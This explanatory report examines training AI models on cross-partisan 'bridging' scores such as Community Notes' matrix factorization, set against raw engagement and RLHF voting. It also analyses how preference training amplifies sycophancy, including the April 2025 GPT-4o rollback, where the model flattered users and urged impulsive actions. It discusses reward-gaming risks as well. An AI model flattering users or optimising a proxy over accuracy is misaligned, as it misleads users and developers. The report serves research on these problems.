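# Steering AI models by cross-partisan agreement instead of raw user feedback

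## Three ways to turn people's reactions into a training signal

A bridging signal is a score that is high for a piece of text only when people who usually disagree both approve of it. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An algorithm then publishes the notes that win approval across camps. Some researchers, including members of the Community Notes team, now want to use the same kind of score to train AI models. Developers already train chatbots on people's reactions, but they mostly count those reactions without considering who gave them. The hope is that bridging would make it harder for a large or well-organised group to steer a model in its favour.

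### How human judgements train a model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers turn it into an assistant partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, the model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. Second, the developer trains another model, the reward model, on those choices to predict how people would rate new answers. Third, the developer adjusts the original model until its answers score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Without the penalty, models often end up producing nonsense that scores well.

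The middle step largely determines whose opinion counts. A common way to fit a reward model to paired choices gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 65 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(65/35), or about 0.62. The gap is the same whether the other 35 are a random mix of raters or every rater from one party. Casper and colleagues object that current methods model differences among raters as noise, so "when preferences differ, the majority wins". Such differences are common. In three RLHF projects they cite, agreement among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%.

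The procedure doesn't require a particular kind of judgement. A developer can use clicks, votes or a bridging score, and the model will move towards responses that score higher on the chosen measure.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether immigration lowers the wages of native-born workers, and the model produces two candidate answers. The partisan answer is an unqualified yes, plus a sentence blaming the politicians who let it happen. The common-ground answer is a short summary of the research, in which the average effect is small and the effect on workers who did not finish high school is still disputed. For illustration, suppose 1,000 people see both answers, 700 from a camp that wants less immigration and 300 from a camp that wants more.

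| | Partisan answer | Common-ground answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, shares and replies | 550 | 250 |
| Approval in the larger camp | 630 of 700 (90%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |
| Approval in the smaller camp | 30 of 300 (10%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Approval overall | 66% | 60% |
| Approval in the less favourable camp | 10% | 60% |

Engagement means the actions a product logs, such as clicking, sharing, coming back, writing another message or tapping a thumbs-up. Social networks built their feeds on it, and *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) describes the loop that follows. Divisive posts attract attention, the ranking gives them more of it, and people who want money or status then produce more divisive posts. In the example, the partisan answer wins by 550 to 250. Its total includes furious replies from people in the smaller camp, because an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one.

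A majority or average vote asks people for their judgement instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Angry replies no longer count, but the partisan answer still wins, by 66% to 60%, because its side is bigger. Votes between pairs of options also ignore how strongly people prefer one to the other. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value one option at 1, and value another at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The first option wins the vote, although the second is worth 4 on average. This report counts both engagement and votes as raw user feedback, since neither score depends on who reacted.

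The bottom row of the table uses about the simplest possible bridging signal, which scores an answer by its approval in whichever camp likes it less. With this signal, the common-ground answer wins by 60% to 10%. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) draw the same contrast for social media feeds in *Bridging Systems*. Engagement-based ranking lifts a post for a user when similar users liked it, whatever dissimilar users thought of it, while bridging-based ranking lifts a post that both kinds of user liked.

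Real systems have no list of who belongs to each camp, so they infer the camps from past ratings. Community Notes does this with a statistical method called matrix factorization. Meta (2025), which runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, illustrates the idea with three imaginary raters. Alex and Harshita rate five notes about football videos as helpful, and Maria rates all five as not helpful. None of the notes appears, despite the two-to-one majority, because Alex and Harshita have no history of disagreeing. When all three later rate a new note as helpful, that note has a better chance of appearing. A "camp" is therefore only a pattern in the ratings, which may follow party lines in the United States and other divisions elsewhere. Meta has asked its Oversight Board for advice on countries where people disagree less or are divided along ethnic lines.

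None of these calculations checks facts, so a false answer that both camps liked would score as well as a true one. The designers of Community Notes are counting on this being rare. In an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, *The Making of Community Notes*), Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, argues that people who have disagreed substantially tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate.

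### Brigading, polarization and sycophancy

Brigading is organised rating by a group that wants to push an item up or down. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), by reporters at Columbia University's Tow Center, describes a case from March 2025. An account called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to rate a Community Note on one of its posts as not helpful. The note had started showing publicly about three hours after its author proposed it, and it stopped showing about a day after the appeal. Nobody outside X knows how many subscribers voted, so the appeal may not have been the cause, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

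One can measure resistance to brigading by adding hostile ratings and seeing how the scores change. If 300 extra accounts join the larger camp in the immigration example, approve the partisan answer and reject the common-ground one, the partisan answer's overall approval rises from 66% to 74% and the common-ground answer's falls from 60% to 46%. The partisan answer's bridging score stays at 10%, because the new accounts don't affect approval in the smaller camp. But the common-ground answer's bridging score drops from 60% to 42%, so it would now fail if the developer had set a pass mark of 50%. A one-sided group therefore gains little under this rule by promoting its own favourite, but it can still bring down the scores of answers it dislikes, which is what Shadow of Ezra was asking for. The rule works less well if the 300 accounts first build up a rating history that places them in the smaller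 camp. The partisan answer then scores 55% and the common-ground answer 30%. Apparent cross-partisan agreement produced by coordinated accounts is called synthetic consensus.

Ovadya and Thorburn separate two common meanings of polarization. Ideological polarization is distance between people's policy positions, and affective polarization is dislike of people in the other party. For a model's answers, the simplest measure is the gap in approval between camps, which is 80 points for the partisan answer and zero for the common-ground one. Establishing whether reading such answers changes how people feel about each other is much harder. Researchers usually ask people to rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and track the difference.

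*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale. It used a browser extension to re-rank the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States for up to six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants split between a control group and five alternative rankings. Together, the alternatives narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. That is small, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The result supports bridging signals less than it first appears to, because the ranking closest to one did not significantly reduce polarization on its own. That ranking replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. The two rankings that did have a significant effect on their own were one that promoted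 constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and one that added news from credible outlets.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023 Casper and colleagues judged that RLHF can amplify it in some cases, but thought it unclear how much of it RLHF causes. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for sycophancy in April 2025. A direct test is to ask a model the same question several times, each time with a different hint about the user's politics, and count how often the substance of the answer changes.

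Chatbots are more exposed to this fault than public notes are, because each user gets a separate answer. A model that could guess each user's camp might give the partisan answer to the 700 and the opposing partisan answer to the 300, and get 90% approval from both, which is higher than either answer in the table. A bridging signal prevents this only if both camps rate the same text. Ordinary chat logs don't provide such ratings, so the developer has to show one answer to people on both sides. Even then, the signal could still reward flattery that everyone enjoys.

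### From opinion maps to Community Notes

Sorting people by how they vote and then looking for what the groups agree on predates Community Notes. Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, lets participants post short comments and vote on each other's. It groups people by their voting patterns and shows how much support each comment has in each group. Taiwan has used it to inform digital policy.

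Twitter, now X, used a simple vote before it adopted bridging. Its product team had the idea for crowd-written notes around the end of 2019, when fact-checkers were slow and many users did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. The pilot, Birdwatch, opened in January 2021 with 500 contributors and a separate website. Twitter was already aiming for broad agreement. Inquirer Technology's *Twitter unveils 'community-driven' effort to fight misinformation* quotes Keith Coleman, the executive in charge, as hoping to put notes on tweets once there was "consensus from a broad and diverse set of contributors". But Baxter and colleagues recall a cruder method, in which a note simply needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful".

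A supermajority rule still only counts votes, and the team planned to publish its code and data, so anyone could work out how many votes an attack needed. The engineers spent a long time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, before a bridging algorithm did best in their tests. They also ruled out inferring people's viewpoints from likes or other engagement, because they wanted the algorithm to run entirely on public data. Twitter expanded the system to all its US users in late 2022 under the name Community Notes.

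Ovadya had meanwhile pointed to Birdwatch as an early trial of a more general approach, and the 2023 paper with Thorburn gave the field its vocabulary. They define bridging as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", in feeds, online consultations or citizens' assemblies. They state that the goal is to make conflict more constructive, and that people need not end up believing the same things. Approval from both camps is one measurable stand-in for that goal, but it is much narrower, since two people can both like a note and trust each other no more than before.

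On Community Notes today, a contributor writes a short note with a source and attaches it to a post. Other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The algorithm then assigns the note one of three statuses: Currently Rated Helpful (CRH), Currently Rated Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Only a note with helpful status appears under the post for everybody, and in practice it needs at least ten ratings to get that status. Between September 2025 and March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 8.9% of human-written notes reached helpful status, as did 18.0% of notes from the AI writers that X began admitting that September. The great majority of notes stay in Needs More Ratings, some because too few people rated them and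 some because their support, even if a majority, came from one side. Human contributors still do all the rating, and X says its own staff cannot edit a note.

Every published note therefore leaves a record of what people on different sides were willing to accept. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these records as training data. In its scheme, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), a reward model predicts how different types of rater would judge a draft note. The model that writes the notes is then trained on a bridging score calculated from those predictions.

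Community Notes uses the score to sort the notes people submit. Under the proposal, a developer would repeatedly push a model towards text that scores higher, and strong pressure on an imperfect measure tends to damage the thing it was meant to measure. Li and colleagues expect problems of this sort, such as notes that persuade raters on both sides without being accurate, or that settle into one bland, inoffensive style. A score that works well for choosing among notes could therefore still be a poor reward for training a model.

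## How a bridging score is computed and made into a reward

Community Notes works from a large, mostly empty table of who rated which note and how. It has to estimate each rater's viewpoint and each note's quality together, because every rating reflects both.

### The Community Notes model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), a team at Twitter, set out the method in *Birdwatch*. It is a form of matrix factorization, a technique that became famous through a contest to predict film ratings on Netflix. A helpful rating counts as 1 and a not helpful rating as 0. "Somewhat helpful", a later addition, counts as 0.5. The model predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as a sum of four terms:

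predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ, the global intercept, is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u, the rater intercept, is how much more or less lenient this rater is than the others.
- f_u · f_n is the rater factor multiplied by the note factor. Both are positions on the same scale of viewpoints. A note at +0.8 gains 0.4 with a rater at +0.5 and loses 0.4 with a rater at −0.5.
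- i_n, the note intercept, is the support that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. Community Notes uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

To find the values, the algorithm makes the following total as small as it can:

Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part sums the squared errors over existing ratings only. The rest is regularization, a penalty on large values that helps keep the model from overfitting sparse data. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i at 0.15 and λ_f at 0.03, so the penalty on a large intercept is five times the penalty on an equally large factor. The fit therefore uses viewpoint to explain ratings where it can, and the intercepts account for the rest.

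Each factor is a single number, so the model has room for only one axis of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. The axis has no preset meaning, but according to *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, negative values on X roughly correspond to the political left and positive values to the right. The signs are arbitrary, since flipping all of them leaves every product unchanged.

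A note gets helpful status if its intercept reaches 0.40. In the original version, a note with an intercept of −0.08 or lower was labeled Currently Rated Not Helpful, and notes in between stayed in Needs More Ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaming Consensus* that X's production system still has one dimension and typically a threshold of 0.40, though X has added other checks around the core model. One of these, according to *Community Notes by X*, raises the threshold to 0.5 when enough raters give a note the same negative tag.

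### Two notes with 80% approval

If μ + i_u is 0.3 for every rater and we ignore regularization, each rating of a note, minus 0.3, should equal i_n + f_n · f_u. Plotted against the raters' factors f_u, this is a straight line with slope f_n and height i_n where f_u is zero.

Note A has eight raters at +0.5 who rate it 1 and two at −0.5 who rate it 0. A line through the original ratings rises from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5 and passes through 0.5 in the middle, so the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and note A stays hidden. Note B has five raters on each side, and on each side four rate it 1 and one rates it 0. The line is flat at 0.8, so the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and note B appears.

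Both notes have 80% approval. More support from the same side wouldn't raise note A's score. With eighty supporters at +0.5 instead of eight, its approval would be 98%, but the line would run through the same two points, so the score would still be 0.2. The extra votes are only further evidence that people at +0.5 like the note, which the term f_u · f_n already accounts for.

Without the two opponents, the ratings would not determine the slope. If a note C had ten raters, all at +0.5 and all rating it 1, any line through that single point would fit perfectly, including a flat one that would give the note a score of 0.7. Regularization then determines the line. With the published penalties, the best fit has a note factor of about 0.77 and an intercept of about 0.31, so note C stays hidden. If intercepts and factors both had a penalty of 0.15, the intercept would be about 0.55 and the note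 would appear. Wojcik and colleagues chose the unequal penalties because they would rather miss some good notes than publish bad ones.

Regularization also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, which makes sense because a few ratings are weak evidence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) shows how. A rating's residual is what remains after subtracting the general level, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. If the rest of the model stays fixed, a note's score is the sum of its ratings' residuals divided by n + λ, where n is the number of ratings and λ is the penalty. If the residuals average 0.5 and λ is 1, two ratings give a score of 0.33, ten give 0.45 and fifty give 0.49.

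With λ at 0.15 the discount is small, though, and it depends on how the penalty is counted. Selvam and colleagues put the penalty inside the sum, so it applies once per rating and shrinks all scores by the same proportion, however many ratings a note has. The original system also used minimum counts, ignoring notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten because estimates from so little data were too noisy.

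### What a standard reward model does with the same disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model, the formula for paired choices given earlier, has no term like f_u. A reward model fitted to pooled ratings would therefore have no basis for scoring note B above note A, since each has eight approvals out of ten.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, such a model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule studied in social choice theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons with the other candidate answers that it would win across the whole population. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer must equal its real one, because otherwise a small change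 in the answer's score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the scores put the answers in the same order as the real win rates. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score.

The Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two answers, but with more, the result depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the immigration question again has 700 people in one camp and 300 in the other, and we add a third answer that is partisan toward the smaller camp. The larger camp ranks its own partisan answer first, the common-ground answer second and the smaller camp's answer last. The smaller camp ranks them in reverse. The larger camp's answer wins 70% of its comparisons, the common-ground answer 50% and the smaller camp's answer 30%.

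Adding two watered-down versions of the larger camp's answer changes the ranking, even though nobody has changed their mind. The smaller camp dislikes these versions less than the original, and the larger camp still prefers them to the opposing answer. Everyone prefers the common-ground answer to both new versions, so its average rises to 75%. The original partisan answer stays at 70% and drops to second place.

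Halpern and colleagues write that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, while Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it can sacrifice a minority. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. When asked whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, most customers prefer other content. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of advice they need. Pooled training can favour compromise only if the pool happens to contain the right alternatives, which helps to reconcile these seemingly conflicting descriptions. Halpern and colleagues note that language models make the problem worse because they produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can shift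 Borda scores. Weighting each answer by how distinctive it is reduces the problem, but someone then has to define when two answers count as similar.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people, even with unlimited data, because comparisons don't record how much people care.

Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. In the example with five answers, members of the larger camp could falsely rank the common-ground answer below the two watered-down ones. If slightly more than 100 of the 700 did so, that answer's average would fall below 70% and the partisan answer would win again.

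Some developers reduce several people's judgements of a pair to a single majority label. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the procedure into another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. The partisan answer wins all four of its contests in the example, so it comes first whatever else is in the pool. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) see this as an advantage. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, they prove that majority labels guarantee the top score to any answer that beats every other one by majority. The same guarantee holds when only one person labels each pair, which they take to be common practice because extra labels cost money. But the "majority" is then just that one person, so the theorem doesn't establish that the reward follows the wider population. Xiao and colleagues also show that standard RLHF fails a fairness condition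 they call group preference matching, which is meant to protect subgroups whose preferences differ.

A reward model can contradict even a unanimous preference, because all its scores come from the same parameters and it can't score each answer separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can score one answer higher even when everybody prefers the other. This happens when the features that separate the two answers matter little for fitting the rest of the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss makes the model's rankings follow unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

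The more basic obstacle to bridging is that ratings aren't linked to the people who gave them. If each person makes one comparison and the result is an even split, it may be that nobody cares much, or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. The data look the same in both cases, so no calculation can pick out the answer with broader appeal. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the different types of voter. A developer who wants a bridging signal therefore needs to record which ratings came from the same person, even if that person stays anonymous.

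### Products, minimums and averages

Polis, the consultation tool, works with distinct groups of voters instead of positions along a line. Its group-aware consensus score for a comment is a product across those groups:

consensus = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_k, where P_g = (1 + agree votes in group g) / (2 + all votes in group g)

The added 1 and 2 keep a group with very few votes from producing an extreme value. Each group contributes one factor to the product regardless of its size, so low agreement in any group reduces the whole score.

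Worst-group reward goes further and ignores everyone except the least satisfied group:

reward = min(r_1, r_2, …, r_k)

Here r_g is the average or predicted approval in group g. This is the rule from the bottom row of the earlier immigration table.

The Community Notes score is less strict than either. When the two camps sit equally far from zero, as in the worked example, the score is the average of their approval rates minus the 0.3 for leniency. Each camp counts equally, but strong approval from one can make up for weaker approval from the other. Note D, which was approved by all five raters on one side and three of the five on the other, shows the difference.

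| | Note A | Note B | Note D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in one camp | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Approval in the other camp | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Community Notes score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Worst-group approval | 0% | 80% | 60% |

All three rules reject note A. Community Notes scores B and D equally, Polis scores B slightly higher, and the worst-group rule scores B clearly higher. Economists call the product rule Nash welfare. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the product is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second.

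When a developer trains a model on the approval of the least satisfied group, it also matters whether the developer takes the minimum before or after averaging over answers. Suppose a model gives the larger camp's partisan answer half the time and the smaller camp's the other half, and each answer gets 90% approval from its own side and 10% from the other. Each camp's approval averages 50%, so taking the minimum after averaging gives the model a score of 50%. Taking the minimum for each answer first gives it only 10%, because this method gives a high score only when both camps approve of the same answers.

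Some alternatives to pooled scoring don't reward agreement either. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and trains a model whose answers no rival model could beat, on average, in a vote of the whole population. This handles circular preferences better, where a majority prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. But when one answer beats every other by majority, the ideal solution always gives that answer, which in the immigration example would be the larger camp's partisan answer.

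Siththaranjan and colleagues propose another way to avoid divisive answers, without using groups. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and the developer trains on a value near the bottom of that range. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The most cautious version of their method did so for 13.4%, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. However, the raters in that test disagreed because they had different instructions, not because of politics. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that models of this kind don't keep track of which judgements came from the same person.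 They couldn't distinguish notes A and B, since both have eight ratings of 1 and two of 0.

### From score to reward

All these formulas need ratings, but a model in training produces far more text than people can rate. RLCF, proposed by Li and colleagues, therefore uses predicted ratings from different types of rater, which might be defined by position on the viewpoint scale. The developer combines these predictions into an expected intercept for each draft note and uses it as the reward.

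Suppose the reward model covers three types of rater, at −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and we again subtract 0.3 for leniency. For a draft note that corrects a false claim but includes a jab at the politician who made it, the reward model predicts ratings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The fitted line is at 0.7 when the rater position is zero, so the reward is 0.4. Without the jab, the predicted rating is 0.8 for all three types, so the reward is 0.5. Removing the jab lowers the predicted rating by 0.1 at +0.5 but raises it by 0.3 at −0.5 and by 0.1 at 0. Training moves the model towards the second draft because its reward is higher.

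Once the raters' positions and leniency are fixed, a note's intercept is a weighted sum of its ratings. The developer can therefore compute the expected intercept by putting the average predicted ratings into the formula, without simulating thousands of individual votes.

A reward model could predict the final score directly, but Li and colleagues prefer to predict how each type of rater would rate a note. This lets the developer see which side would object to a draft, and replace the intercept with a product or a minimum without collecting new ratings. Notes that never reached a clear verdict can still be used for training, because each rating shows how one kind of person reacted. Li and colleagues also suggest asking raters for written explanations, which a model could use immediately to revise a note and which could later serve as training data.

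The strength of the training matters as much as the score. In the ideal solution of the usual RLHF objective, training multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(k × reward), where k is the training strength the developer chooses. If k is 10, the gap of 0.3 between notes A and B makes B about twenty times more likely, relative to A, than it was before training. An error of 0.1 in the predicted intercept then changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. A small error affects publication only near the 0.40 threshold, but it affects training anywhere on the scale because the reward has no threshold. For the same reason, training keeps favoring higher scores even among notes that are already good enough to publish.

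To offset the pull towards a single safe style, Li and colleagues suggest adding a reward for notes that are new in style, framing or research. They don't specify how to measure novelty or how much weight it should get. In their scheme, the predicted score guides how notes are written, but human raters still decide which ones the public sees.

### Giving more weight to informative raters

The basic model corrects for each rater's viewpoint and leniency, then gives what remains of every rating equal weight, so someone who checks the sources counts as much as someone who taps a button at random.

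The original system dealt with this by excluding some raters. After a first round of scoring, it compared each rater's early ratings with the provisional verdicts. It removed raters who matched fewer than 66% of them, along with people who had written too many poor notes, and then scored everything again. Wojcik and colleagues report that these filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. That is a severe cut, and it penalises people for disagreeing with the outcome even when they have good reasons. Two papers from 2026 replace the cut with gradual weights, but they use different criteria for what makes a rater informative.

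Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater, a quality sensitivity ρ_u, which can't be negative:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

If ρ_u is 1 for every rater, this is the ordinary model. A high value means that the rater's judgements, once corrected for viewpoint, track the estimated quality of the notes. A value of zero means that a note's quality doesn't help predict how the rater will judge it, so the rater has no influence on the quality scores. The algorithm estimates ρ_u together with the model's other parameters, without any outside source of truth.

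They tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the ordinary model to reach the same accuracy. Nobody has a list of true scores, so they measured accuracy as closeness to the score a note would settle at with many ratings. In artificial data where they knew which raters were good, ρ_u ranked a good rater above a bad one more than 94% of the time. The weights also reduced the effect of simulated attacks.

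*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weights raters by consistency. The method first fits the ordinary model and measures how far each person's ratings fall from the model's predictions, then weights each rater by one divided by the variance of those errors. If one rater's errors have a variance of 0.04 and another's 0.16, the first rater counts four times as much. A person who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep full influence, as long as the disagreement follows a stable pattern. In the paper's tests on Community Notes data, this method predicted unseen ratings better than the deployed algorithm.

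Goyal and colleagues considered weighting raters by consistency and rejected it. A strict partisan who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other is very predictable, because the viewpoint term explains nearly all of their ratings. Weighting by consistency would give this person a lot of influence over quality scores, even though their ratings reveal nothing about quality. In the quality-sensitive model, the same person would have a ρ_u near zero. But that model still rewards agreement with a quality estimate that comes from the other raters. If people knew that their influence depended on this agreement, some might start to guess the consensus instead of giving their own opinion, which is the behaviour that Alimohammadi and colleagues want to discourage. For a training reward, it would be a mistake to treat either set of weights as a measure of truthfulness.

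### What the method takes for granted

The first assumption is that one main axis explains most disagreement. This is reasonable in US politics, and Goyal and colleagues cite research in which a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in Congress. But suppose that the left and the right are each split over a foreign war, and only supporters of one side in the war rate a note about it. The note would have approval from both ends of the left–right scale and score highly, despite being completely one-sided about the war. Adding a second dimension could fix this in principle, but a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of all notes, and Goyal and colleagues warn that extra dimensions may mostly fit noise.

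The model also relies on honest rating histories, because it estimates a rater's position only from past ratings. There is some evidence that incentives distort these ratings. In September 2022, Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match the final verdicts. New contributors need it to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint match and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The new rule may not explain the whole change, because the programme was also expanding quickly and newcomers can shift everybody's estimated position. But long-standing raters shifted more than new ones, which is consistent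 with people adapting to the rule.

Regularization keeps new raters near zero until they have a history, so they count as neutral, and neutral raters have the most direct effect on a note's score. If five newcomers at zero rated note A helpful, its score would rise from 0.2 to 0.42 and the note would appear, whereas five more supporters at +0.5 would change nothing. This is why the minimum number of past ratings matters.

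Finally, each item needs many ratings from both sides. Note A's score depends on the ratings of only two opponents. If one of them had rated it helpful, the score would have been 0.45 instead of 0.2. In the early Birdwatch data, half of all notes had four ratings or fewer. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so a developer who wants to reward it for bridging has to rely almost entirely on predicted ratings. The reward model must then be trained on enough text rated by both sides to predict how each would react to something neither has read.

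## What happened when raw user feedback steered models

A thumbs-up rating in ChatGPT comes from the person who asked the question, who is usually the only one to read the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, and within days it had to withdraw the updated model.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short statement OpenAI published after withdrawing the update. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with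 every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

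A new signal can do this even if the old one is unchanged, because each signal's influence depends on its share of the total reward. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

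OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results from removing one change at a time. It said that user memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, but it is impossible to tell from this incident by how much.

Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it. The test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and if people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward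 it in a test that measures the same kind of reaction.

Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the metrics looked good and OpenAI released the update. It later said this was the wrong decision. OpenAI now says that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the metrics look good. It has also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try certain updates early.

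OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might catch flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret, but each person would still be judging only their own conversations. The company announced more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, and said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Only this last plan might involve people judging a shared default, and OpenAI did not say how it would combine their views.

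### Why training on preferences can amplify flattery

Researchers had seen this problem in ordinary RLHF before the GPT-4o incident. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. But training increased only some forms of sycophancy, and the model they studied was already sycophantic when RLHF began.

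Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training makes it worse. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Ideal RLHF, as described earlier, multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(k × reward), where k is the strength of training. If the model originally agrees with probability p, the new probability is:

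p_new = p × M_agree / (p × M_agree + (1 − p) × M_correct)

M_agree is the average of e^(k × reward) over the agreeing answers that the original model would give, and M_correct is the same average over its corrections. Sycophancy grows exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. If a model almost never agrees with the false belief, its p is close to zero, so it has little sycophancy to amplify.

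Only average rewards matter when training is weak, but a few very high rewards can matter more when it is strong. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time and every correction gets a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0.2, but one in ten is so charming that it gets 1.5. The average reward for agreeing is 0.33, so the reward model seems to favour honesty. If k is 1, training reduces agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. If k is 3, agreement rises to 50%, because training has made the charming answers far more common. A developer who checked only average rewards, or tried only light training, would miss this increase.

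The rewards come from people's choices. When the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds of a rater choosing the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons but only 1% do in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and weak training would reduce sycophancy. When the Bradley-Terry model fits only approximately, the bias has to be larger than the error before the result is certain.

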